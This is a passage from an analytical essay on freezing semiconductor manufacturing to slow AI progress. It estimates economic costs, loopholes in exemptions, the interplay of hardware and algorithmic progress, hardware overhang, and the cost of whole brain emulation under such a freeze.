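Most workers in existing fabs would keep their jobs under a node freeze, and fabs employ fewer people than their cost suggests. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2005 study which found that labour made up less than 10% of costs in the newer American fabs. Chip design needs more people: hundreds of engineers worked on Intel's Pentium 4 for five years, and for a year or more, a couple of medium-sized chip designs employ as many electrical engineers as a fab does. Designers would still have plenty of work because better circuits would be one of the few legal ways to improve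 a chip. The job losses would fall on the people who develop new processes, materials and machines.

The skills of engineers who develop new chip manufacturing processes would be the hardest to recover. A process engineer who was 30 at the start of a thirty-year freeze would be 60 at the end, and almost nobody younger would ever have brought a new node into production. ASML already has trouble keeping the knowledge behind its machines from the 1990s, even though those never went off the market. Governments could pay companies to maintain research teams, but funding ASML's teams at half the company's 2025 research budget would cost about €2.4 billion a year, to develop products that no one could sell. Keeping these teams would also preserve the ability to break the agreement.

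Gwern uses Tokugawa Japan's suppression of firearms as evidence that a determined state can make a technology decline. Historians disagree about how far the suppression went, but Japanese gunmaking fell far behind. Planners of a freeze would have to accept the same result for chipmaking or fund efforts to prevent it.

Taiwan would lose the most relative to its size, because so much of its economy and its importance to allies depends on TSMC's lead. Under a node freeze, rivals in South Korea, the United States and China would catch up. The Netherlands would lose less under a node freeze than under a ban on new fabs, because ASML could still sell machines for extra capacity at the permitted node and earn money from servicing. A ban on new fabs would remove most of its EUV sales. South Korea's position depends on memory, so a freeze limited to processors would spare it, but a halt on accelerators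 would remove the customers for its most profitable product.

The United States would bear most of the financial shock from a halt. Knaan Harpaz reports that the seven largest technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500 in early 2026 and that AI investment supplied between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025. He expects a halt to cause a severe market correction and probably a recession, which would affect ordinary people through their pensions. He says stopping in 2023 would have cost only tens of billions of dollars of venture capital, so the cost rises with each year of delay. Companies could still sell AI chips under a node freeze, so the market should fall much less.

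Gwern expected costlier processing power to hurt poor countries and low-power uses, such as the chips embedded in other devices. Poorer countries would feel a node freeze late. Cheap phones use processes several generations behind the newest, so they could keep improving for years before they reached the cap and progress slowed, and factories would keep getting cheaper to run in the meantime. A tight quota or a ban on fabs would affect poorer buyers at once, because richer customers could outbid them.

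### Exemptions and where they leak

The cheapest freeze would cover only AI accelerators. Phones, PCs and servers could still move to new nodes, which would avoid most of the losses in the productivity table. But ordinary chips can also do AI work. Many new laptops have circuits rated at 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a fiftieth of an H100's rate. On paper, about 5,800 of these laptops running at 50% utilisation could complete 10^24 operations, the limit for a training run in the MIRI draft treaty, in 100 days.

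In practice the laptops would do far worse, because home internet connections are much too slow for ordinary training methods and training usually needs more precise numbers. But the exempt chips would keep getting cheaper. If the price of their computing power fell by 25% a year, the same job would cost as much after ten years as about 330 laptops do today. Gaming cards would become a loophole sooner, as Chinese companies showed by buying a million or more of them in 2026. Server processors are also hard to separate from AI hardware. Wei listed processors for AI systems among the sources of TSMC's growing demand, so exempting all processors would exempt part of an AI data centre.

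If regulators set the limit by performance and memory speed instead of by product name, Nvidia could sell gaming cards just under the limit, and buyers could combine them. To stop that, governments would have to lower the limit until it again affected games, film production and engineering software.

Licences for scientific machines would protect weather services, medical researchers and others who use accelerators for purposes other than AI. They would work under a quota or a halt, because existing lines could make the permitted chips. They would make little sense under a node freeze. A new-node fab that served only science might make 50,000 chips a year, which a full-sized fab could make in about a day. If the fab cost $20 billion and its owner spread that over five years, construction would add $80,000 to the cost of each chip.

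A licensed scientific machine can also train AI. The earlier estimate was that a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes 11,600 H100s, so 50,000 exempt accelerators could support four such runs at once. Governments could put the machines in monitored centres and let researchers send in their jobs. Universities would then lose some freedom and face delays, and institutes in countries without such a centre would depend on other countries for access.

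A tax on AI chips would avoid a ban and raise money to compensate the losers, but it would have to rise every year to stop the price of compute from falling. In the middle forecast for a frozen node, a chip costs $13,000 after ten years, and housing and electricity add $21,000 over its working life. To hold compute at its starting price, the tax on that chip would have to reach about $135,000. Anyone who smuggled a chip past the tax would save that amount. The tax would not restrain a government that bought chips for its own project, because the government would be paying the tax to itself.

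### The machines that already exist

Defenders of a hardware moratorium reply that stopping new production takes nothing away from current users. Knaan Harpaz argues in *We need a hardware moratorium now* that existing chips and cloud services would keep handling today's work, and that only the next generation of training runs would be lost. He also thinks businesses have barely started to use the AI systems they already have, so these systems would change the economy for years even without further progress.

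The reply is strongest in the first few years, and it applies better to a node freeze than to his own proposal. Under a node freeze, a hospital whose image-processing server failed could buy an equivalent one, because the permitted lines would still be running, while under a full halt it would have to find a used one. If accelerators lasted six years on average and failed at an even rate, a full halt would shrink the stock by a sixth of its original size each year, leaving less than a tenth halfway through the sixth year. The MIRI draft avoids this shrinkage by setting its production limit high enough to replace ageing hardware.

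Allowing people to replace their machines would still leave out those who do not yet have one. A clinic in a country that is only now building its health system needs additional computers, and with a fixed stock, it could get them only if someone else gave theirs up. Replacement also would not make up for lost improvement, which accounts for nearly all the harm from a node freeze. A weather service would keep its computer, but its forecasts would improve little more than half as fast.

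## How much time a freeze buys

If algorithms improve at the slow end of the range Barnett cites, a perfect freeze adds about two years to the time before a hobbyist can afford a forbidden training run. If governments also cut AI research to a small fraction of its present speed, the same freeze could add more than thirty years.

### Combining the two trends

One formula combines cheaper chips with better algorithms:

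cost after t years = starting cost / (h × a)^t

Here h is the factor by which hardware improves each year, and a is the same factor for algorithms. If a is 3, reaching the same capability a year later takes a third as much computation. Epoch AI measured a 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which makes h 1.49. A perfect freeze on price would make h 1.

Take a forbidden run that costs $100 million today, enough for nearly 3 × 10^26 operations at the prices in the earlier example. With h = 1.49 and a = 3, its cost falls by a factor of 4.47 a year, to $22 million after one year and $5 million after two. It reaches $10,000 after about six years. The formula can also give the time directly:

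t = ln(starting cost / final cost) / (ln h + ln a)

The fall in cost from $100 million to $10,000 is a factor of 10,000, which has a natural logarithm of 9.21. Hardware contributes 0.40 to that total each year and algorithms contribute 1.10. A perfect freeze would remove only the hardware contribution, so the fall would take about eight years instead of about six.

### How fast algorithms improve

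The range of threefold to sixtyfold a year that Barnett cites comes from three works. The lowest figure is from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. That study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The highest figure is from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 study, makes a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

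Researchers estimate these rates in two ways. Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft treaty, used the simpler one. Scher measured ability by a model's average score on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each of several ability levels, Scher listed the models that reached it with less calculation than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average across levels fell 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

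Each line was based on only a few models, so the estimates for single levels ranged from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one. A critic suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result because their developers had used computing power wastefully. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average dropped to 44. The critic accepted this but still thought the method overestimated the rate, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were still fairly close, with Scher expecting a 20-fold fall and the critic a 13-fold one.

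The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues then related capability C to the amount of computation F used in training, as C = k × log F + b, where b represents software quality. As b rises, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, and each year's rise cuts the amount needed sixfold. Scher points out that the estimate of k depends on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

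| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's best guess | Mostly pre-training, 2023 to 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The first two ranges are 95% intervals and the last two are 80% intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of two to six times a year, but relies on a single 2024 study. The cost of using finished models provides a cross-check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After they allowed for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, a factor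 of about three remained.

The fast estimates probably overstate what a violator of a ban could achieve. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. Later developers know the capability is possible and can use the first model to produce training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ho mentions an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training computation. If a ban held, nobody would have built the more capable model, so the first violator would have nothing to copy. It is therefore reasonable to assume a threefold gain for a system that doesn't exist yet and a gain of tenfold or more for a copy of an existing one.

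### How the delay depends on algorithms

The table shows how many years it takes for the cost of the $100 million run to fall to $10,000. The middle column assumes a leaky freeze, in which better designs and thinner margins still cut the price of compute. It uses an h of 1.15, close to the middle forecast of about 1.17 for a node freeze.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | No freeze (h = 1.49) | Leaky freeze (h = 1.15) | Perfect freeze (h = 1) |
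|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 11 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| 1.2 | 16 | 29 | 50 |
| 1 (no progress) | 23 | 66 | Never |

A freeze buys less time the faster algorithms improve. A perfect freeze lengthens the wait by the fraction ln h / ln a, where h is the factor by which hardware would have improved each year and a is the factor by which algorithms do. The starting and final costs don't affect this fraction. The wait grows by 36% at a = 3 and by 219% at a = 1.2, which more than triples it. The freeze at least doubles the wait only if algorithms improve no faster than hardware would have, which here is 49% a year.

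Research limits add more time than the freeze, and the two together add far more than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from six years, a perfect freeze adds two years, cutting a to 1.2 adds ten, and doing both adds 44, for a total of 50. If the freeze is leaky and hardware still improves 15% a year, the total is 29 years, because at a = 1.2 that gain is nearly as large as the gain from algorithms.

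The value a = 1.2 is an assumption, and nobody has shown that governments could bring a down that far. At that value, the computation needed for a given capability would halve about every four years, whereas at a = 3 it halves in under eight months.

Algorithmic progress in AI might slow by itself, but the estimates show no slowdown yet, so a plan for the next decade cannot count on one. For algorithms outside AI, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families during the 1970s but a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows, or because people had found the easy improvements first.

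Governments would therefore have to restrict the research itself. Barnett suggests keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks this might be practical because relatively few people can push the frontier forward, and a state that hired many of them for a secret project might attract notice. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state may keep inspectors out of its classified programmes. Restricting researchers would also do much less once AI systems could do the research. Then *a* could rise instead of falling, and the upper rows of the table would apply.

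### Whether less hardware slows algorithms

The formula treats h and a as independent, but AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If more expensive compute slowed their work, a freeze would buy more time than the table shows.

The best evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much extra computation each model needed to reach the same result. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Including innovations described elsewhere, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

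They attribute much of the gap to scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew as the runs got larger. They estimate that the switch to Transformers and a later change in the balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

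If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that bring larger gains as developers train larger models. A ban that stopped training runs from growing would then slow algorithmic progress with or without a cap on chip factories. But their experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and they extrapolated the trends to 10^23, a hundred thousand times further. They also left out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason or follow instructions. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason.

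A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever new algorithms would never have appeared if the price of a calculation had stayed constant, because researchers find them by trial and error and could not have paid for the trials. This is plausible, but it is one person's reading of history.

The AI Futures Model is a forecasting tool from the research group AI Futures Project. With one researcher's settings, it predicts that AI companies will get an "automated coder", a system that can take over their programming work, in 2030. When one of the model's developers reran it with no growth in training or experiment compute from the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, so the wait from 2027 grew from three years to twelve. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late,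 because the computers that companies had already bought kept working.

The model's own assumptions lead to roughly the same answer:

1. Ten times more experiment compute raises research effort 2.5 times, a figure its developers based on interviews and surveys.
2. Experiment compute grows two to three times a year, so it raises research effort by 30 to 55% a year. Growth in human labour adds another 10 to 20%.
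3. Compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without it, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 30% of its normal speed. The slowdown builds up gradually and averages about half over the first twelve years.
4. AI systems also stop gaining from larger training runs, which supply roughly half of their progress. Half of a half is a quarter, which matches the fourfold delay.

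This check shows only that the date follows from the assumptions, not that the assumptions are correct. The developer also used an unreleased version of the model.

The run also caps the quantity of compute, whereas a node freeze affects its price. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only 1.49 a year, or about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from developers spending more. If a perfect price freeze cut the growth of experiment compute from threefold to twofold a year, research effort in the model would grow about a quarter more slowly. Over time, *a* would fall from 3 to about 2.2, and the cost of the $100 million run would take up to 11 years to fall to $10,000 instead of eight.

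The effect would grow later, because companies cannot double their spending every year for decades. Once budgets level off, cheaper chips are the main way to get more compute, so a price freeze would then have close to the same effect as the run that the developer tried. A production quota set in H100-equivalents would have that effect sooner, because it limits the quantity directly.

### Buyers whom the price does not stop

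Holding the price steady doesn't delay a violator who can already pay it. The waits in the table are for somebody with $10,000. With a perfect freeze and a = 1.2, a group with $10 million waits about 13 years, and a government with $100 million doesn't wait at all. A rich state can also make up for worse chips by buying more of them.

A freeze also wouldn't affect chips bought before it began. Barnett warns that governments which expect a ban might stockpile hardware first. Suppose one hides 1,000 H100s, which draw about 1.4 megawatts, well below the level that satellites can reliably detect. In 100 days they could complete about 9 × 10^24 operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year, then after a little over two years a 100-day run would match 10^26 operations with today's methods, and the freeze would not delay it. If algorithms improved only 1.2-fold a year (a = 1.2), this would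 take 13 years. Many of the chips would probably have failed by then, and the government would have to find replacements in a market that inspectors were watching.

### What happens when a freeze ends

Critics of pauses in AI development warn of a "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they were allowed to, especially by using more compute in training. In the usual scenario, governments ban large training runs for some years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, companies immediately train on the better chips, and AI advances suddenly. That could be more dangerous than steady progress, since researchers and society would have less time to adjust to each new system.

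A manufacturing freeze makes this jump smaller. If h stayed at 1.49 through a ten-year ban on training, a dollar would buy 54 times as much calculation at the end as at the start. Under the leaky freeze it would buy four times as much, and under a perfect freeze it would buy no more than at the start. A reader of an AI Impacts article on overhang pointed out that compute may be the bottleneck in AI and that it would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

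Better algorithms could cause a much larger jump. If research tripled training efficiency every year (a = 3), training would be 59,000 times more efficient after ten years, and companies could use the new methods on existing chips the day the ban ended. At a = 1.2, the gain would be about sixfold. Limits on research would therefore shrink the jump when the ban ends as well as lengthen the wait.

Chipmakers might have several new generations of manufacturing technology waiting on pilot lines by the end of a freeze, but building the fabs for them would take three years or more.

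AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of such a jump. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on the record after 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 drivers began to put those engines in cars, and they broke the record repeatedly over two years. Even then, speeds did not quite return to the old trend.

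The article suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and they had to follow strict guidelines when they resumed. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff, and it weakens demand for the inputs that would otherwise have kept improving. Demand for chips may fall less, because people also buy chips for video games and to run existing AI models, as a critic of *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay that defends pauses, notes.

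Some people use the objection to argue that companies should race ahead so that an overhang never forms. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that racing also leads to a jump, because once a company finishes training a very capable system, it can use the same hardware to run large numbers of copies.

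*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm from the claim that it helps less than it seems to. If AI just jumped back to its old trend after a pause, that would support only the second, weaker claim, because the world would still have had the extra time before the jump.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by lifting the freeze in steps. For example, they might permit one new node every two years and relax the limits on training runs separately. Chips would then improve at about the pace they did before the freeze, and governments could stop again if a new system alarmed them.

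This works only if governments choose when the freeze ends. If the freeze collapsed because a large country left, the jump would depend on how quickly the industry could expand and how much algorithms had improved during it.

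## What a freeze does to brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. A team would preserve a brain after death, cut it into very thin slices and image them to find out how its neurons connect. It would then work out how each kind of neuron responds to signals and simulate all the neurons together. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for any animal.

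Some people who want a long halt on AI hope that emulation will arrive during it. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research, accepts that an emulated human would in a sense be a powerful AI with mostly human values. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that emulation could matter only during such a halt. It predicts human-level AI within about 5 to 10 years and emulation decades from now, so emulation could come first only if governments held AI back for that long. Supporters of a manufacturing freeze want to protect such a halt, but a freeze would also slow the fall in the price of the computers that emulation needs.

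### Hardware for emulation, software for AI

Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* treats brain emulation as fairly straightforward engineering that requires an enormous computer. AI built from scratch might need far less computing power, because programmers may find methods that evolution never did, but somebody has to find them. Slower hardware progress therefore makes emulation less likely to come before AI, while slower software research makes it more likely to. Slowing both may only postpone both. Gwern was exploring how a government could hold emulation back, since many people considered it dangerous. Anyone who used his method to get emulation first would be using it for the opposite purpose.

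A faithful emulation has to repeat the brain's own computation, so unlike AI, it gains mainly from better hardware. Suppose a leaky freeze cuts the yearly improvement in hardware from 49% to 15%. By the formula from the previous section, the wait for an affordable emulation becomes 2.9 times as long. If AI algorithms improve by 20% a year, the wait for a cheap forbidden AI run becomes only 1.8 times as long.

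AI may also need much less hardware than brain emulation to begin with. A report for the funder Coefficient Giving estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain's abilities without copying a particular brain. The forum post gives the report's central figure as 10^15 operations a second, about what a single H100 can do.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would follow if a lack of ideas, rather than hardware, were holding AI back. Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they can't run many copies. If ideas are the obstacle, a hardware overhang will build up before somebody has the right idea, and the builders can then run many copies at once,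 which would make a late breakthrough more sudden.

Sandberg mentioned two remedies. Governments could prepare for a late breakthrough, perhaps even through "deliberate slowing of Moore's law", though he doubted that anyone would want this. Or researchers could bring emulation forward by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. If hardware limits emulation, as he expected, these remedies conflict. He also noted that if neuroscience took longest, cheap hardware would accumulate before the first emulation too. In that case a freeze would make the arrival of emulation less abrupt.

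Nick Bostrom also wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that faster hardware was probably undesirable, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, encourage brute-force methods that people understand poorly, and make a sudden jump more likely. He was wary of promoting emulation too, because partial knowledge of the brain might help people build brain-like AI before anyone completed an emulation.

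### What an emulation would cost at today's prices

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Gwern quoted figures up to 10^43, which would mean simulating individual molecules. The experts at the roadmap's workshop thought three levels of detail most plausible, requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations a second, according to AI Impacts (2015).

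The table prices these levels at the average price of computing power from AI chips sold in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar then bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, or about 4.4 × 10^10 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The last two columns use the same yearly improvements as before.

| What the model includes | Operations a second | Price of the chips | Years until they cost $1 billion, no freeze | Years until they cost $1 billion, leaky freeze |
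|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10^18 | $23 million | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in five parts, with connections that vary over seconds | 1.4 × 10^19 | $320 million | 0 | 0 |
| Electrical activity along the branches of each neuron | 10^22 | $230 billion | 14 | 39 |
| The chemistry inside neurons as well | 10^25 | $230 trillion | 31 | 88 |

Under a perfect freeze, the last two prices would never fall to $1 billion. The second row is for the more detailed of the two models that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse. That model leaves out the long-term changes in connections that store memories, so the emulated person could not learn anything new.

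A freeze would therefore matter a great deal if emulation needs 10^22 operations a second, and very little if 10^18 is enough. When Gwern wrote his essay in 2012, no computer could perform 10^18 operations a second. The American supercomputer El Capitan now performs about 1.7 × 10^18, so a freeze would come too late to keep the simplest level of emulation out of reach.

A project could also run its emulation slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, the 10^22 model would need about $2.3 billion of chips for its arithmetic, but simulating one day of thought would take more than three months. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons ran at about 1/120 of normal speed on 14,000 GPUs.

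The prices in the table are probably too low, because AI chips reach their top speed only when multiplying large grids of numbers. A brain simulation consists of many small, scattered calculations that have to use a chip's general-purpose circuits. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second on those circuits, compared with the 5 × 10^14 that the table's method would assume. If the same ratio held for other chips, every price would be about 7.5 times higher.

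Moving data in and out of memory is an even bigger problem. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and a simple simulation would update each one 10,000 times a second. For the model in the second row, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the arithmetic would need 209,000 H100s and storing the data would need 34,000. Moving the data fast enough would need about 9 million H100s, which would cost over $230 billion.

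Programmers can avoid most of that data movement. Neurons typically fire only a few times a second, so a program can update a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating how the synapse has changed since the previous signal. The post estimates that this method would reduce the number of H100s needed to between 10,000 and 40,000, even with long-term learning included. The chips would cost $260 million to $1 billion to buy, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to rent. These figures are uncertain because an AI system wrote most of the appendices that contain them, and nobody has tested the method on so many chips.

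Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory capacity and the links between chips limit large brain simulations more than arithmetic does. Over the past two decades, peak chip speed has grown 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold.

Under a freeze that covered only processors, emulation could therefore still get much cheaper, because designers could put more memory beside each processor without a new node. The largest version in the forum post needs about 3.5 million gigabytes of memory. At the $15 a gigabyte used earlier, that would cost about $50 million, a twentieth of the price of the 40,000 H100s that would hold the emulation. A cap on the memory makers' EUV machines would make it harder to cut costs this way.

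People who hope emulated researchers will make AI safe would still need emulations to be cheap to run. At the post's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs about 200 times as much as a senior professional. If rents followed the price of compute, after ten years the hourly cost would fall to about $740 without a freeze, but only to about $10,000 under a leaky freeze.

### Whether hardware is the slow step

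The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that cheap computers are not enough for brain emulation. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its complete wiring diagram for nearly four decades. A single modern GPU could run a model of its nervous system, but the most advanced simulation of the worm in 2026 reproduces only basic movement and cannot learn.

Researchers mainly lack data about how living neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded every firing of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

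The forum post estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under optical microscopes. It could reduce the scan to 16,000 microscope-years and about $4 billion, if engineers can make the fastest microscopes sharp enough.

Software then has to trace every neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. Better AI tools should greatly reduce the cost, so a ban on AI research would slow emulation unless it allowed work on those tools.

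Researchers would also have to learn how synapses change over hours and days. According to the forum post, a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million. Getting the same number by simulating the molecules would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion. A freeze could therefore make this step much harder if laboratory experiments weren't enough.

Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He adds that it could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives an estimate of a few decades.

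Under an enforced ban, inspections would hold AI back too, so emulation and AI would no longer be in the open race that Gwern described. Which came first would depend on whether emulation was ready before the ban became too hard to enforce. The comparison below uses the $100 million forbidden run from the previous section, with algorithms improving by 20% a year. It assumes that the science of emulation will be ready in 2048 and that running an emulation takes 10^22 operations a second.

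| Event | No freeze | Leaky freeze |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden AI run costs only $10,000 | 16 years | 29 years |
| Scanning and neuroscience are ready | 22 years | 22 years |
| Chips for the emulation cost $10 billion | 8 years | 22 years |
| Chips for the emulation cost $1 billion | 14 years | 39 years |

Without a freeze, hobbyists could afford the forbidden run six years before the science of brain emulation was ready. With a freeze, an emulation project with $10 billion for chips could finish about seven years before hobbyists could afford the run, while a project with $1 billion would finish ten years after they could. If emulation needed only 10^18 or 10^19 operations a second, its chips would already be affordable, and a freeze would do it little harm.

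The result reverses if the science is ready early, say in ten years. Without a freeze, the $1 billion project would then finish after 14 years, two years before hobbyists could afford the forbidden run. With a freeze, it would still need 39 years. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest when emulation needs great detail, has a modest budget and is held up only by hardware. Given the present state of neuroscience, hardware is unlikely to become the only obstacle for at least a decade or two.

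### An exempt machine for emulation

Governments could license a supercomputer for emulation. Under a node freeze, a project that needed only 20,000 H100s could buy permitted chips. Under a production quota, it would need an allowance, but a small one, because Nvidia's expected 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

A machine for the 10^22 level would need about 20 million H100s, nearly a year of Nvidia's output, even if every chip ran at peak speed. It would be far larger than any other AI system, and a government that took control of it could break the ban almost immediately.

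Even the smaller machine could train forbidden AI, as an exempt scientific computer could. At the training speed assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit in 14 hours and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, according to the forum post.

Designers could reduce this risk by leaving out the circuits that multiply large tables of numbers, which an emulation cannot use. With only general-purpose circuits and the same 50% utilisation, the 20,000 chips would take about 2.4 years to complete the run of 10^26. They would still pass the treaty limit in nine days, so inspectors would have to monitor the machine constantly.

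Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and calculate mainly when a signal arrives, would be safer to allow because they are poorly suited to the usual ways of training AI, though researchers might develop new methods that suit them during a ban that lasted decades. Intel's Hala Point, a large neuromorphic system, has 128 billion synapses, so matching the 170 trillion in a human brain would take about 1,300 of them. Governments would therefore have to allow a new industry to grow during the freeze.

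An emulation licence would also have to cover distillation, because an ordinary neural network trained to imitate the emulation might need only a small fraction of the computing power. It is unclear whether the network would still behave like the original person after months or years. The training could be a large AI run of the kind the ban forbids, with an emulated human as the teacher.
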